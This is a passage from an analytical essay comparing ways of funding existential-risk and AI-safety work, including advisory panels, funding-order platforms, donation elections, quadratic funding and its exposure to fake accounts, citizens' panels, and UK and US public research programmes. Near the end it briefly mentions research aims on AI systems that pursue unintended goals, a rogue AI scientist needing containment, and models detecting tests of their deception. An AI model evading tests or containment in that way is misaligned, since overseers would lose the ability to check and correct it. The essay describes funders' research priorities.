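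In 2026, SFC also began asking outside organisations about contested proposals. According to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), last updated on 9 September, SFC considers itself responsible for the effects of the grants it helps to make, so it reserves the right to refuse one, most likely because the possible harm outweighs the benefit. It invited organisations that it had previously recommended for funding or worked with to give opinions on 30–35 proposed grants. Each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain.

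Early messages to the recommenders and speculation grantors described the panel as having a vote on grants and the power to veto them. SFC later called this a miscommunication caused by confusion inside the company, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility. SFC says the panel only advises and that SFC itself decides whether to help with a grant.

That distinction may mean little to an applicant whose grant SFC refuses after several negative opinions. SFC usually tells recommenders how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its staff and the funders can see who gave them. Four of the nine organisations agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All but the Center for Human-Compatible AI appear in SFF's 2025 list, with recommendations totalling almost $2 million, so these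 three might be judging rivals for the same money. SFC's description of the panel includes no rule about conflicts of interest.

Still, some check of this kind seems sensible. The S-process lets one enthusiastic recommender get a project funded, and other people in the same area may recognise a danger the recommender missed. An outside panel would be more convincing if its members had no stake in the budget, gave written reasons and shared them with the applicant.

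### Lightcone Commons

The critic hoped that SFF's funders would switch to a new system if it proved better. Habryka launched that system in July 2026 as Lightcone Commons. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, and had helped develop SFF's software. The new platform keeps the core of the S-process but drops many of its requirements.

Evaluators now write a funding order, which describes how they would spend money from the first dollar to the last, instead of drawing a separate curve for each project. An evaluator might fund Alpha until another dollar would do no more good there than at Beta, then fund both until Gamma looks equally good. For the recommender in the earlier example, the order would be $80,000 to X and then equal shares to X and Y. The result is the same, but evaluators don't have to say whether a dollar is worth 10 or 6, which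 should prevent some of the errors that troubled SFF. They must still judge where one project stops being better than the next.

Funders also write orders, which can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder might let Alice direct the first million and then split the next between Alice and Bob. Anyone planning to give away at least $100,000 a year can take part and bring their own evaluators.

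When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one will fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. If their budgets are equal, each pays half of the first $100,000, and the second pays the remaining $50,000.

| Case | First funder pays | Second funder pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | $50,000 | $100,000 |
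| First funder's budget is three times as large | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| First funder leaves the project out | $0 | $150,000 |

The last row shows why funders might be tempted to cheat. The first funder can save $50,000 by pretending not to care about the project, and the project still gets its $150,000. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* describes this as a general problem in charity, where, unlike in investing, everyone would rather give last. The same problem caused the game of chicken among Manifund's regrantors over Timaeus and Apollo.

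Mowshowitz admits that participants can game the system a little but thinks others would notice. By default, all funders and evaluators can see each evaluator's funding order. That probably works well among eight funders who mostly know one another but may work less well among hundreds of strangers. Funders can change their minds until the end of a round, when everyone has to approve the final allocation. Anyone who doesn't pay within two months of approval can't take part again.

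### Less work for evaluators, more choice over what to read

Unlike SFF, Lightcone Commons doesn't require recommenders to attend meetings or at least skim every application, and applications don't need a speculation grant to get equal treatment. It also has no tracks and gives no special bonus for matching pledges. Outside sponsors can still invite applications on a theme. For example, the research organisation Ought sponsors one such call, and applications to it also enter the main round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

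The application has four required parts, and people can edit it after submitting. Habryka planned a round every three months, with answers two months after the first deadline. A commenter calculated that some applicants could wait five months, which is no better than at SFF. Habryka replied that later rounds should take about two months on average. He added that monthly rounds, perhaps from early 2027, could cut the wait to two or three weeks.

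Letting evaluators choose what to read means that none of them has to read all 200 applications, but at Lightcone Commons an application in an unfashionable field might not attract any evaluator. SFF has at least tried to have one recommender look into every eligible application. Habryka's staff read everything first and rate each application from one to five stars, and busy evaluators will probably use these ratings to decide where to start. One commenter asked how much the ratings would affect where the money went, which is a fair question given how much influence New Zealand's three-person panels had over a supposedly random process.

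Habryka also chooses the evaluators, except those the funders bring in. The seven confirmed for the first round included Mowshowitz and Soares, both recent SFF recommenders, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Caleb Parikh, who ran two of the contributing funds, and Habryka himself were also evaluators. They disagree about many things, but most come from the same small community, and giving each of them a separate list won't correct any blind spot they share.

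Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders route through them, and the platform takes another 3%, although large funders pay less. An evaluator who directs $3 million would earn $60,000. Habryka expects a new evaluator to need at least 60–80 hours for the first round, so that would be up to $1,000 an hour. Good pay should attract people who would never volunteer a month of their time to a charity. But the pay depends on how much money an evaluator moves rather than on what the projects achieve, so evaluators have a financial reason to please rich funders and none to advise them to delay giving.

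### Direct grants and no vetoes

Funders can give people budgets to make immediate grants to projects that can't wait for a round. These direct grantors resemble SFF's speculation grantors. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards that project $25,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the project gets the other $15,000. If the round awards the project nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller. A grantor who makes ten such grants, seven of which are later endorsed in a round, gets back $70,000 to grant again.

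This rewards grantors for predicting what the round's evaluators will like, because their budgets don't run down when they are right. A grantor who backs ideas the evaluators don't understand will run out of money, even if the ideas are excellent. Funders can reduce this problem by topping up the budgets of grantors whose choices came close to being funded.

Nobody on the platform can block another funder's grant. Habryka wants people with strongly opposed worldviews to be able to use it together, and a veto would let each side stop the other's projects. Evaluators have to check for fraud, and Lightcone can refuse to handle a payment, but the funder can then send the money directly. A harmful project therefore needs only one willing funder. The same danger arose with the Future Fund's regrantors.

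SFC and Lightcone use nearly the same algorithm but take opposite approaches to grants that might do harm. SFC keeps the right to refuse a grant and consults organisations with interests of their own, while Lightcone lets each funder decide and relies on argument to change their minds. Lightcone's approach seems reasonable for most AI safety research, where a bad grant will usually just waste money. It is harder to defend for work on dangerous viruses, where a funder could ignore every objection and make a grant that harms people who had no part in the decision.

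### The first round and the end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The funders that Habryka announced in July had tentatively planned to give about $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave the same amount, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. Together they accounted for roughly 60% of the total. Two anonymous donors planned to give at least $5 million between them. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to give about $2 million each, and two individuals offered $300,000 in total.

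Lightcone Commons has since decided the first round's grants. In its November list of funders, Manifund put the platform's 2026 giving at $45 million. The second round isn't due to finish until January 2027, so the first probably gave well above the $15–25 million Habryka had forecast.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed after the July announcement, and by November the Transformative AI Fund had succeeded it. The old fund had been one of the few places where people without connections could ask for a small grant. Lightcone Commons had already imported the old fund's recent applications, along with some from Manifund and grantmaking.ai. This saves applicants from filling in several forms, but the same few evaluators may then decide on an application wherever it was first sent.

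## Community votes and randomly chosen panels

At SFF and Lightcone Commons, several evaluators have a say, but the donors choose which of them to follow. Carla Zoe Cremer, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, wants effective altruists to make funding decisions together. Cremer wrote *EA Structural Reforms*, a list of proposals, for funders who had said they wanted to support criticism of the movement. It separates ideas Cremer was fairly sure about, including collective funding decisions within five years, from ideas that needed more study.

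The plan would start with funders choosing a safe cause area and letting groups distribute small pots of money under different rules. Under each rule, people would publicly collect and weigh arguments, then vote. Subject experts would always take part. Depending on the decision, they might vote alongside a random sample of effective altruists, or alongside anyone in the movement or beyond it. Meanwhile, another random sample would review the decisions of one existing funding committee. This review looks like the easiest experiment to run, since it takes no money or power from anyone. It would show how often ordinary members disagree with the professionals.

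Cremer says experts' votes should have appropriate weight but doesn't give a figure, and the figure can determine whether experts or members control the result. If 10 experts and 90 members vote, the members can easily outvote the experts when every vote counts the same. If an expert's vote counts nine times as much as a member's, the two groups have equal weight. If it counts twenty times as much, the experts win whenever they all agree, however the members vote.

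*Doing EA Better* repeats the five-year demand. It also calls for the big funders to be split into smaller independent bodies within three years, and for donors to place much of their wealth in trusts that the movement controls. Like *Democratising Risk*, it appeals to research on the advantages of diverse groups, and it adds that groups should also be fairly equal and open to outside information. It criticises effective altruists for being remarkably alike: mostly white men in their twenties or thirties, from well-off families, who studied a narrow range of subjects at elite universities. If that's true, a vote among them would add little diversity, however many people took part.

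### Whose money it is

In *The EA community does not own its donors' money* (2023), Nick Whitaker objected that donors who take advice from some members of a movement don't owe the movement control of their fortunes. Whitaker asked what reformers would do if Moskovitz and Tuna refused to give it up. Organisations could jointly turn down Open Philanthropy's grants, but perhaps hundreds of people would have to risk their jobs, and new donors would stay away from a movement that treated its donors like this. Whitaker also thought that Open Philanthropy's leaders made better decisions than almost any other effective altruist, let alone a random group, and that hardly anyone had argued otherwise.

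The point about ownership is correct, but much of what Cremer asks for is compatible with it. Effective altruists regularly tell strangers how they could spend their money better, and reformers can try to persuade Moskovitz in the same way. The objection is stronger against the trusts in *Doing EA Better*, because a donor who has handed over a fortune can't take it back if the new managers manage it badly.

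Some specialists think they have a claim to a say in how the money is spent, because they took badly paid jobs on the understanding that other effective altruists would earn or raise it and that both groups would help decide how to use it. Someone who could earn $200,000 in industry and accepts 30% less gives up $600,000 over ten years. Donors can back out of this arrangement at any time, even after a researcher has put in years of work that can't be taken back.

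This seems fair to the people who made such a bargain, though many donors would say they never did. It also doesn't lead to one person, one vote. The person who made this argument under Whitaker's post believes that a few people have done most of the good. If so, a fair division would give those few most of the influence.

In the same discussion, Alexander Berger, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, objected that the usual moral case for democracy supports giving power to everyone a decision affects, not to a self-selected movement. Another commenter added that an effective altruist has no better claim to decide about bed nets than the people in Kenya who would sleep under them. Berger was more persuaded by the argument that extra decision-makers would notice things the current ones miss, but he thought this might support more regranting rather than votes.

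### Who would get a vote

Moskovitz replied to Whitaker that he had seriously considered Cremer's proposal but had given it up because he couldn't see how to define the electorate. He had asked Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, whose later organisation had come to favour sortition (choosing decision-makers by lot from a population). Rosenstein still thought it was effectively impossible to do this well except among the residents of a place or everyone in the world.

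People can join a movement just to get at its money. Moskovitz recalled that outsiders had nearly taken over the San Francisco branch of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, in 2015, and doubted that membership fees would keep such people out. Some commenters suggested weighting votes by karma, the points users earn when others like their posts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Another replied that a determined student could probably collect 40–60 points an hour. If each point controlled $10, a student posing as an effective altruist could gain control of $400–600 an hour.

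*Doing EA Better* suggested combining several signs of commitment, such as years of donating, working for an effective altruist organisation or building up local groups. Few people would fake all of these for a small chance of being drawn. Simple arithmetic partly supports the proposal. If 500 of 5,000 eligible people were infiltrators, a random panel of 50 would contain about five of them, and the other members could easily outvote them. In an open vote with low turnout, the same 500 might win.

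Moskovitz thought the voting criteria made sense but were a long way from democracy. Someone would also have to decide who counted as a member. One commenter expected arguments over whether people who make AI more powerful should qualify, or whether Bankman-Fried could vote from prison.

Moskovitz also asked why anyone needed his blessing for a small trial. He suggested that reformers could run one with other donors' money, and if the grants looked good, Open Philanthropy might support it. That's a reasonable challenge, but *Doing EA Better* was written mostly by people living on insecure grants or savings, who weren't in a good position to take it up.

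### Popular causes and different mistakes

Even the right electorate might choose familiar causes over neglected ones. As evidence, Moskovitz cited a climate fund that was among the top-rated options on Giving What We Can's website, although climate change already attracts a lot of money. This is weak evidence, because Giving What We Can gives the top-rated label to a dozen funds on the advice of evaluators, not donors.

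If 101 people vote independently on whether a project is good, and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if the project is strange enough that each person is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time. Voting magnifies whatever tendency the voters have, so it works worst on projects that most people misjudge, which probably included AI safety in 2015.

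One commenter accepted that democratic institutions would have worse flaws than the present ones but still wanted to try them alongside the present ones, because two flawed systems may be better than one. Someone else replied that this depends on whether the two systems have different flaws. If the main funder misses 40% of good projects and an independent community fund misses 60%, only 24% go unfunded by both. If the community fund misses everything that the main funder misses, 40% still go unfunded, and adding the community fund takes money away from the better judge.

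Effective altruists have at least run small votes, so there is some evidence about what they choose.

### The EA Forum's donation elections

Since 2023 the EA Forum has held donation elections, in which users decide how to divide a fund among charities. Anyone with an old enough account can vote. *Giving Season 2025 Announcement* limited voting to accounts that existed when the post went up, which stopped people from creating new accounts to get extra votes. *Donation Election Fund* explains that donating to the fund doesn't bring extra voting power.

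| Year | Voters | Money | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 341 | $34,856 | Rethink Priorities, a fund for new charities, EA Animal Welfare Fund |
| 2024 | 485 | $25,599 | Rethink Priorities, EA Animal Welfare Fund, Shrimp Welfare Project |
| 2025 | 314 | $15,213 | EA Animal Welfare Fund, Shrimp Welfare Project, Against Malaria Foundation |

None of the winners of the 2025 election, the latest with published results, works mainly on existential risk, although Rethink Priorities, a research group, covers some of it. The three elections distributed about $75,700, less than 0.02% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025 alone. The money came mostly from users. *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (Tremlett, 2025) reports that only 44 people gave to the fund in 2025, so most voters were directing someone else's money.

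The voting rules help explain why existential-risk groups got nothing. In 2023 each voter divided points among 24 candidates. The organisers removed the candidate with the fewest points, rescaled each voter's remaining points, and repeated this until three candidates were left. Voters initially gave 22% of their points to work on reducing existential risk, and the Long-Term Future Fund had the second-highest total, but it was the last candidate removed. Dividing the money in proportion to the initial points would have given risk reduction about $7,700.

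The later elections asked voters to rank the candidates. At each step the charity with the fewest first choices dropped out, and its votes moved to each voter's next choice. In 2024 Pause AI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, was the first choice of 43 voters, more than two of the winners, Rethink Priorities (32) and the Shrimp Welfare Project (36) (Tremlett, 2024, *2024 Donation Election Results*). But only 166 voters ranked Pause AI US, compared with about 250 for each winner. One reader found that 10 of the 44 voters who ranked every candidate put Pause AI US last. The rule favours charities that many people find acceptable, whereas the S-process can give a large grant to a project that one person loves.

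The results also don't fit the fear that voters will pick popular causes. A charity that makes the deaths of farmed shrimp more humane would sound strange to most people, and Good Ventures had recently stopped funding that kind of work. In Tremlett's *Donation Election Discussion Thread* (2024), one voter chose three animal charities that Open Philanthropy could no longer support, and disclosed a connection to two of them. Votes like that correct for a main funder's limits. Several voters in 2023 said they worked on one cause, such as existential risk, but thought another needed donations more. Voters who gave nothing to existential-risk groups may therefore have thought those groups had enough money, rather than that the risks didn't matter.

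A less flattering explanation is that people vote for names they know. One voter in the *Donation Election Discussion Thread* was sad that the election so resembled a popularity contest, with people backing familiar organisations and their own side of the movement. The organisers also showed who was leading during the vote, and *Donation Election 2025 How to Vote* accepted that people would use this to vote tactically.

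### How quadratic funding works

Elections of this kind give every voter the same power, however much they care. Quadratic funding lets people show how much they care by giving money, but rewards projects for the number of their supporters more than for the size of the gifts. If a project receives gifts g₁, g₂ and so on up to gₙ, its total should be

(√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ)²

Under the formula, a hundred gifts of $1 give a project a total of (100 × √1)², or $10,000, while one gift of $100 gives it (√100)², or $100. A sponsor would have to add $9,900 to the donations in the first case and nothing in the second. Sponsors seldom have enough money for this, so in practice the formula gives each project a score, and the projects share a fixed pool in proportion to their scores.

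The formula comes from an argument about public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. If S is the sum of the square roots of the donations, a donor who has given g and adds a cent raises the total by S/√g cents. For each of the hundred people who gave $1, that is a dollar for every extra cent. A donor who cares only about their own benefit keeps giving until the last cent brings them exactly a cent's worth of benefit. At that point, an extra dollar in the project is worth √g/S dollars to them. Across all the donors, these values add up to S/S, or 1, so the project should stop growing there, because the last dollar is worth exactly a dollar to the donors together.

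The argument assumes that donors spend their own money and that a sponsor pays the full amount the formula sets. The formula also counts only what the project is worth to people who give. Most of the benefit of preventing extinction would go to people who aren't born yet and can't give, so even in theory the formula underfunds existential-risk work unless today's donors care about them.

### EA Community Choice

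Manifund tried quadratic funding in August 2024 with $200,000 from an anonymous effective altruist. According to Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice*, participants got $100 each to give away, and another $100 for each of seven signs of involvement, such as pledging a tenth of their income, organising a group, or having 100 karma. Half of the money funded these budgets, and half was the matching pool. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* lists 340 participants. The budgets were first come, first served, and ran out within hours, so people who were asleep or at work could easily miss out.

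A long-standing member with $800 had eight times as much to give as a newcomer with $100, but if both gave everything to the same project, the member's gift would add only 2.8 times as much to the sum of square roots.

Manifund's record of the matching grants shows 54 of them, worth $99,230.

| Type of project | Grants | Matching money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety or biosecurity, by its title | 11 | $4,307 | 4% |
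| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1 | $24,628 | 25% |
| Act I, a study of AI models and people interacting in groups | 1 | $14,830 | 15% |
| Animals | 15 | $37,723 | 38% |
| Everything else | 26 | $17,742 | 18% |

The share that went to existential risk was therefore 4% without Lightcone and Act I, or 44% with them. Lightcone runs LessWrong and an event venue, which matter a great deal to people who work on AI risk but also host a lot that is unrelated to AI risk. The round also asked people to reward projects that had helped them personally as effective altruists, so it didn't really test which risks they thought most important.

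Under quadratic funding, four projects received 64% of the matching pool, and half of all the projects got less than $500. A rule that rewards broad support gives the most money to projects that many people already know, and the donation elections seem to have done the same.

The voters may have seen something that professional funders miss, though. *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* (Arepo, 2024) describes how Arepo and a partner divided $600 over three "date nights". Arepo found the animal projects noticeably better planned than the AI ones, and suspected that the best AI projects were absent because large funders had already paid for them. Arepo's partner was surprised at how often they disagreed. If each evening took two hours, they spent one person-hour for every $50 they gave, compared with roughly one hour for every $2,600 among Manifund's regrantors. That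 would be a terrible rate for a professional, but they enjoyed the evenings and wanted to do it again.

The rules allowed participants to give money to their own projects, and some did. Arepo noticed that most people with a project gave it nothing, while the few who funded their own gave it everything they had. Those few didn't find out anything about other people's work, and nobody learned anything from their choices.

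The round had little protection against harmful projects, because Manifund's checks were as limited as in its regranting programme. Manifund had paused two of about 160 earlier grants after members of the public raised concerns. It was also inclined not to allow negative votes, because they might cause bad feeling. One commenter called this irresponsible, given that a project could increase existential risk. Another replied that a few people with a grudge could use negative votes to silence someone. If each opposing gift subtracted its square root, five people giving $1 each could cut the score of a project with twenty $1 supporters from 400 to 225, whether the project was dangerous or merely unpopular.

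### One person with a hundred accounts

Quadratic funding pays people to pretend to be a crowd. If someone splits a gift of g equally among k accounts, the project's score becomes

(k × √(g/k))² = k × g

so a hundred accounts multiply the score by a hundred. Suppose an honest project has 50 supporters who give $10 each, for a score of 25,000. A cheat has the same $500, and the two projects share a matching pool of $100,000.

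| How the cheat gives $500 | Cheat's score | Cheat's match | Honest project's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 500 | $1,961 | $98,039 |
| 10 accounts | 5,000 | $16,667 | $83,333 |
| 100 accounts | 50,000 | $66,667 | $33,333 |

Each extra account brings in about $650 on average, so identity checks would stop a cheat who cares only about money if faking an account cost more than that.

Real people can also raise their projects' scores by trading donations, without any fake accounts. If two organisers each give $100 to their own project, both projects score 100. If each gives $50 to both projects, both score 200, although each organiser has still given only $100. One commenter on the announcement thought most people would consider such a trade perfectly fine, and another said it basically was. Manifund wasn't very worried about cheating, partly because nobody could withdraw the money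 for themselves, but that is less reassuring when people can give to projects they run.

Gitcoin, which funds open-source software in the cryptocurrency world, has far more experience with this problem. Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* describes two parts of a Gitcoin round held in October 2025. Donors had to provide enough evidence of identity to show that they were probably real people, and only gifts above $1 earned a match. One part had a $200,000 matching pool. Its 55 projects received 2,361 donations, and each project could get at most $10,000 in matching, or 5% of the pool. If Manifund had used a 5% cap, its top four projects would have received at most $20,000 instead of about $63,700.

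The organisers also changed the formula to give more influence to people who support an unusual mix of projects and less to people who all back the same project. A hundred fake accounts that give to one project therefore earn a smaller match. Giveth still found some fake accounts that had passed the identity checks, but excluding them had "no practical influence" on the results under this formula. That is encouraging, although Giveth could only test the effect of accounts it had caught.

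This protection can also reduce the matching funds that real communities receive. After an earlier round, a project asked about its match, and Giveth's *GIV-a-Palooza Round Results & Wrap-up* (2024) explained that most of the project's donors had given only to that project, so they had relatively little influence. A formula can have trouble distinguishing a village that loves its school from a cheat with a hundred accounts. Existential-risk work could easily lose matching funds this way, since people who care about it may well give to nothing else.

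### Austria's Guter Rat

A random draw from a country's residents avoids most of these problems, because nobody can make extra accounts or briefly become a resident to take part. In 2024 Marlene Engelhorn, an heir to a German chemical and pharmaceutical fortune, let a panel chosen this way, the Guter Rat für Rückverteilung (Good Council for Redistribution), give away €25 million, the great majority of her inheritance. Austria had abolished its inheritance tax in 2008, and Engelhorn argued that she had received wealth and power without doing anything for them or paying any tax.

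The organisers wrote to 10,000 randomly chosen residents aged 16 or over. They selected 50 of those willing to take part, so that the panel roughly matched the population in age, income, region and other characteristics. The panel met in Salzburg over six weekends between March and June, heard from experts and worked with professional moderators. Engelhorn had no veto over its choices. The panel couldn't give the money to its own members, to businesses or to groups with unconstitutional or inhumane aims. The money would have gone back to Engelhorn if the members had failed to reach a widely supported decision.

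They agreed on 77 organisations, which received about €325,000 each on average. The grants ranged from €40,000 to €1.6 million, with the largest going to an Austrian nature conservation society. Most recipients worked on social problems, the environment or democracy, mainly in Austria.

Members received €1,200 for each weekend. If all 50 attended all six, that came to €360,000, or 1.4% of the money, before travel, hotels, moderators and staff. If each weekend included twelve hours of work, the members spent 3,600 hours, or one hour for every €7,000. That is close to the figure for Coefficient Giving's staff, so a panel of ordinary residents isn't obviously an extravagant way to give money away. The process took about five months from announcement to result, as long as some applicants wait for SFF.

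Critics complained that much of the money went to left-leaning groups, including Attac Austria and the Momentum Institute, which both campaign for wealth taxes, as Engelhorn does. This doesn't prove that anyone steered the panel, since people may well come to care about inequality after spending six weekends discussing an heiress's fortune. But whoever frames the question and picks the experts has a lot of influence over people who are new to a subject, and nobody ran a second panel with different experts to see how much the results would change.

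Others objected that the panel existed only because one rich person had chosen to create it. Engelhorn largely agreed, since she wanted the state to tax such fortunes. The Guter Rat moved funding decisions from the donor to a panel about as completely as any case here, but the money came from a single inheritance and ran out after one round.

Chance also affects what a small panel thinks. If 55% of a population favours a project, there is more than a one-in-four chance that a purely random panel of 50 won't have a majority for it. Matching the panel to the population reduces that chance only a little, and it can't remove the difference between people who accept an invitation to join a panel and people who don't.

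A panel for existential risk would need a narrower question than Engelhorn's. Some effective altruists expect that a panel with complete freedom would cut spending on AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and think that fixing the subject would be undemocratic. Others reply that every citizens' assembly starts from a set question, and that there is little evidence of what people would choose after hearing the arguments. A funder could test this fairly cheaply by giving a panel a small pot and a list of grants that its staff found hard to choose between. The staff would need to remove projects whose details are too dangerous to discuss with 50 strangers, so experts would still make the most sensitive decisions.

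### People elsewhere and people not yet born

Fifty Austrians can speak for Austria much better than for the rest of the world, which an existential catastrophe would also affect. Rosenstein also suggested using the whole world as the electorate. A panel of 50 drawn in proportion to population would have about nine members each from India and China, two from the United States, and none from most countries. The organisers would need interpreters and a good list of the world's residents, which doesn't exist. Some governments might also pressure members from their countries.

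A cheaper option is to ask people what they value and let experts apply the answers. GiveWell did some research of this kind in 2019, and a commenter on Whitaker's post wanted an organisation to find out what a world democracy would vote for. A survey can reach far more people than a panel, but respondents answer without hearing the arguments, which matters more for an unfamiliar risk than for a familiar one such as malaria.

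Nobody can survey people who don't exist yet. The same commenter mentioned the Future Design movement, which proposes that some members of a decision-making body should speak for future generations, and suggested that animals could have advocates too. On a funding panel, such a member could at least object when the others favoured projects with quick, visible results. But the people they speak for can't correct them or vote them out. Cremer and Kemp complained that a few people in the field with unusual values claim to know what the future needs, and an appointed advocate could easily do the same.

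Someone would also have to choose how many seats represent future people before the panel meets, since a random draw can't set that number. Allotting seats in proportion to population would give future people nearly all of them, because they may vastly outnumber everyone alive. That is close to strong longtermism, which Cremer and Kemp thought most people wouldn't share. With two seats out of 50, future people's representatives would be heard but would lose almost every contested vote.

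## Public research money

Marlene Engelhorn, the heiress behind the Guter Rat, wanted the state to tax fortunes like hers. Governments already spend tax money on research and decide where it goes. If enough public money went to existential-risk work, the field would depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna, without anyone having to persuade them to give up control.

Three examples of public funding for AI safety research come from the UK and the US. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities, created Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed the newer AI Forge programme with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the US standards agency.

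| | Alignment Project | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £27 million | $20 million planned | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle |
| Known private share | £5.6 million from OpenAI, other amounts unpublished | $5 million from Open Philanthropy | No figure |
| Who set the topics | The institute, with expert advisers | NSF and two private partners | Government agencies and eight AI companies |
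| Who chooses | Assessment panel, then a selection board | NSF, after merit review | A governing council |
| Who can apply | Organisations in any country | US universities and some US nonprofits | US universities and military academies |
| Projects | 60 | 11 in the first round | None listed yet |

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute wants to know how people can stop AI systems from endangering collective security even when the systems try to, and how developers can build systems that don't try to do so. It sets out these questions in *Our priority research areas*, and most existential-risk funders would recognise them as their own.

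The programme began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New partners brought the total to £27 million in February 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, four technology companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), and private funders such as Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money. If the 60 projects share the full £27 million, they get an average of £450,000 each. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects.

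The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's researchers judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity, and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then had about three weeks to improve its proposal with help from one of these researchers, called a research sponsor. A separate selection board made the final decisions, and the institute kept sponsors off it to avoid "advocacy bias" (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025).

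About 7.5% of all applicants won, compared with 59% of shortlisted teams. Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage, which the institute's own staff judged. Similarly, New Zealand's small panels decided more than the draw that followed.

The winners came from a wider range of fields than most existential-risk funders reach. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how incentives, and an AI system's ability to remember or forget, could shape its behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to steer a model towards safe behaviour. The FTX Future Fund had hoped its open call would attract outsiders, but it mostly heard from people already in the field. The institute may have done better partly because it carried a government's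 name, used an application that suited universities, and gave people six weeks to apply.

In February the UK AI Security Institute promised to open a second round of the Alignment Project in the summer, and the UK government repeated the promise in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute's page for the programme, *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. An organisation that had budgeted for the second round would have had to go back to its private donors.

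### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023) is the clearest case of an existential-risk funder paying into a public research scheme. The call for proposals carried the logos of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures beside the NSF's. It offered $10 million a year for two years, for projects of up to $1.5 million lasting three or four years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total.

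The NSF described the programme as building on the joint goals of all three partners. Parts of the call resemble an AI safety agenda. It listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures of concern and invited work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models. The call excluded projects that made a system safer only by making it more accurate. It also excluded research on protecting systems from attackers, which later became one of AI Forge's three main subjects.

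The first awards look more conventional. Most of the 11 projects NSF listed, worth $10.9 million in total, concern robots, self-driving cars, power grids or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Only two are mainly about generative AI. One, at Harvard, seeks mathematical assurances that such systems will behave as intended in the near and long term. The other, at UCLA and Illinois, is developing ways to check and enforce limits on what a model generates.

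Open Philanthropy seems to have influenced the wording of the call much more than the kind of research that resulted. One possible reason is that reviewers preferred familiar engineering to stranger proposals, as Avin would expect. Another is that few people submitted anything strange. The list of winners doesn't show which is right, because it leaves out the rejected proposals. In either case, a donor who wants research on the possible loss of control over advanced AI gets a diluted version of it this way, though that may reassure someone who worries about donors' influence.

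The programme covered only the 2023 and 2024 budget years, and the NSF has since archived the call.

### AI Forge

DARPA's AI Forge has no published figure for its share of private funding, but AI companies helped choose what it studies. According to the guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), eight leading AI companies met officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies in January 2026 and agreed on the research challenges. DARPA also drew on the US government's AI Action Plan and on talks with the people who wrote it.

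The result is 15 challenges, five each on understanding how models reach decisions, keeping them under control and protecting them from attack. Several would fit easily into an existential-risk funder's portfolio. For example, DARPA wants secure ways to contain an AI scientist that goes rogue, and tests for deception that still work when a model identifies them as likely tests.

Other challenges follow from what the armed forces want. Continual learning lets a system keep changing as new data arrive, which also gives an enemy a way to corrupt it. DARPA holds that the benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make such systems secure. A funder worried mainly about catastrophe might first have paid for a study of whether the military should use them at all. Making AI obey its operators also removes only some of the danger, because they can still use an obedient system as a weapon.

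AI Forge's selection process is unusually restrictive. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website. If several arrive, only the first that meets the rules gets a review. Central Connecticut State University therefore gets as many proposals as MIT, but each university has to choose among its teams without outside review or let its fastest team take the slot. A governing council invites some teams to pitch and then picks the winners. Eleven of the 13 government sponsors on the site are military or intelligence bodies. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents.

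The projects last 12 months. DARPA told universities to expect several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, though it capped awards in the first cycle at $1.5 million, excluding computing costs. That cycle has closed, and according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, the dates of the next have not been announced. The programme's site lists 129 participating institutions and no active projects. It may omit projects whose contracts are still being negotiated, but there are no results to judge.

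### How private priorities enter public calls

Public funders have a better claim to speak for the public than a wealthy couple or their advisers do, because elected governments set the funders' budgets and voters can remove those governments. Voters' control is very indirect, though, since hardly anyone votes based on research grants.

Co-funding weakens the claim further. Open Philanthropy paid $5 million, a quarter of the NSF programme's funding, and as a partner helped define the subject on which the NSF would spend the rest. If it had spent that money alone, it would have controlled the topics of all the research it funded. By paying into a shared programme, it gave up control over the choice of projects but gained some influence over $20 million of research.

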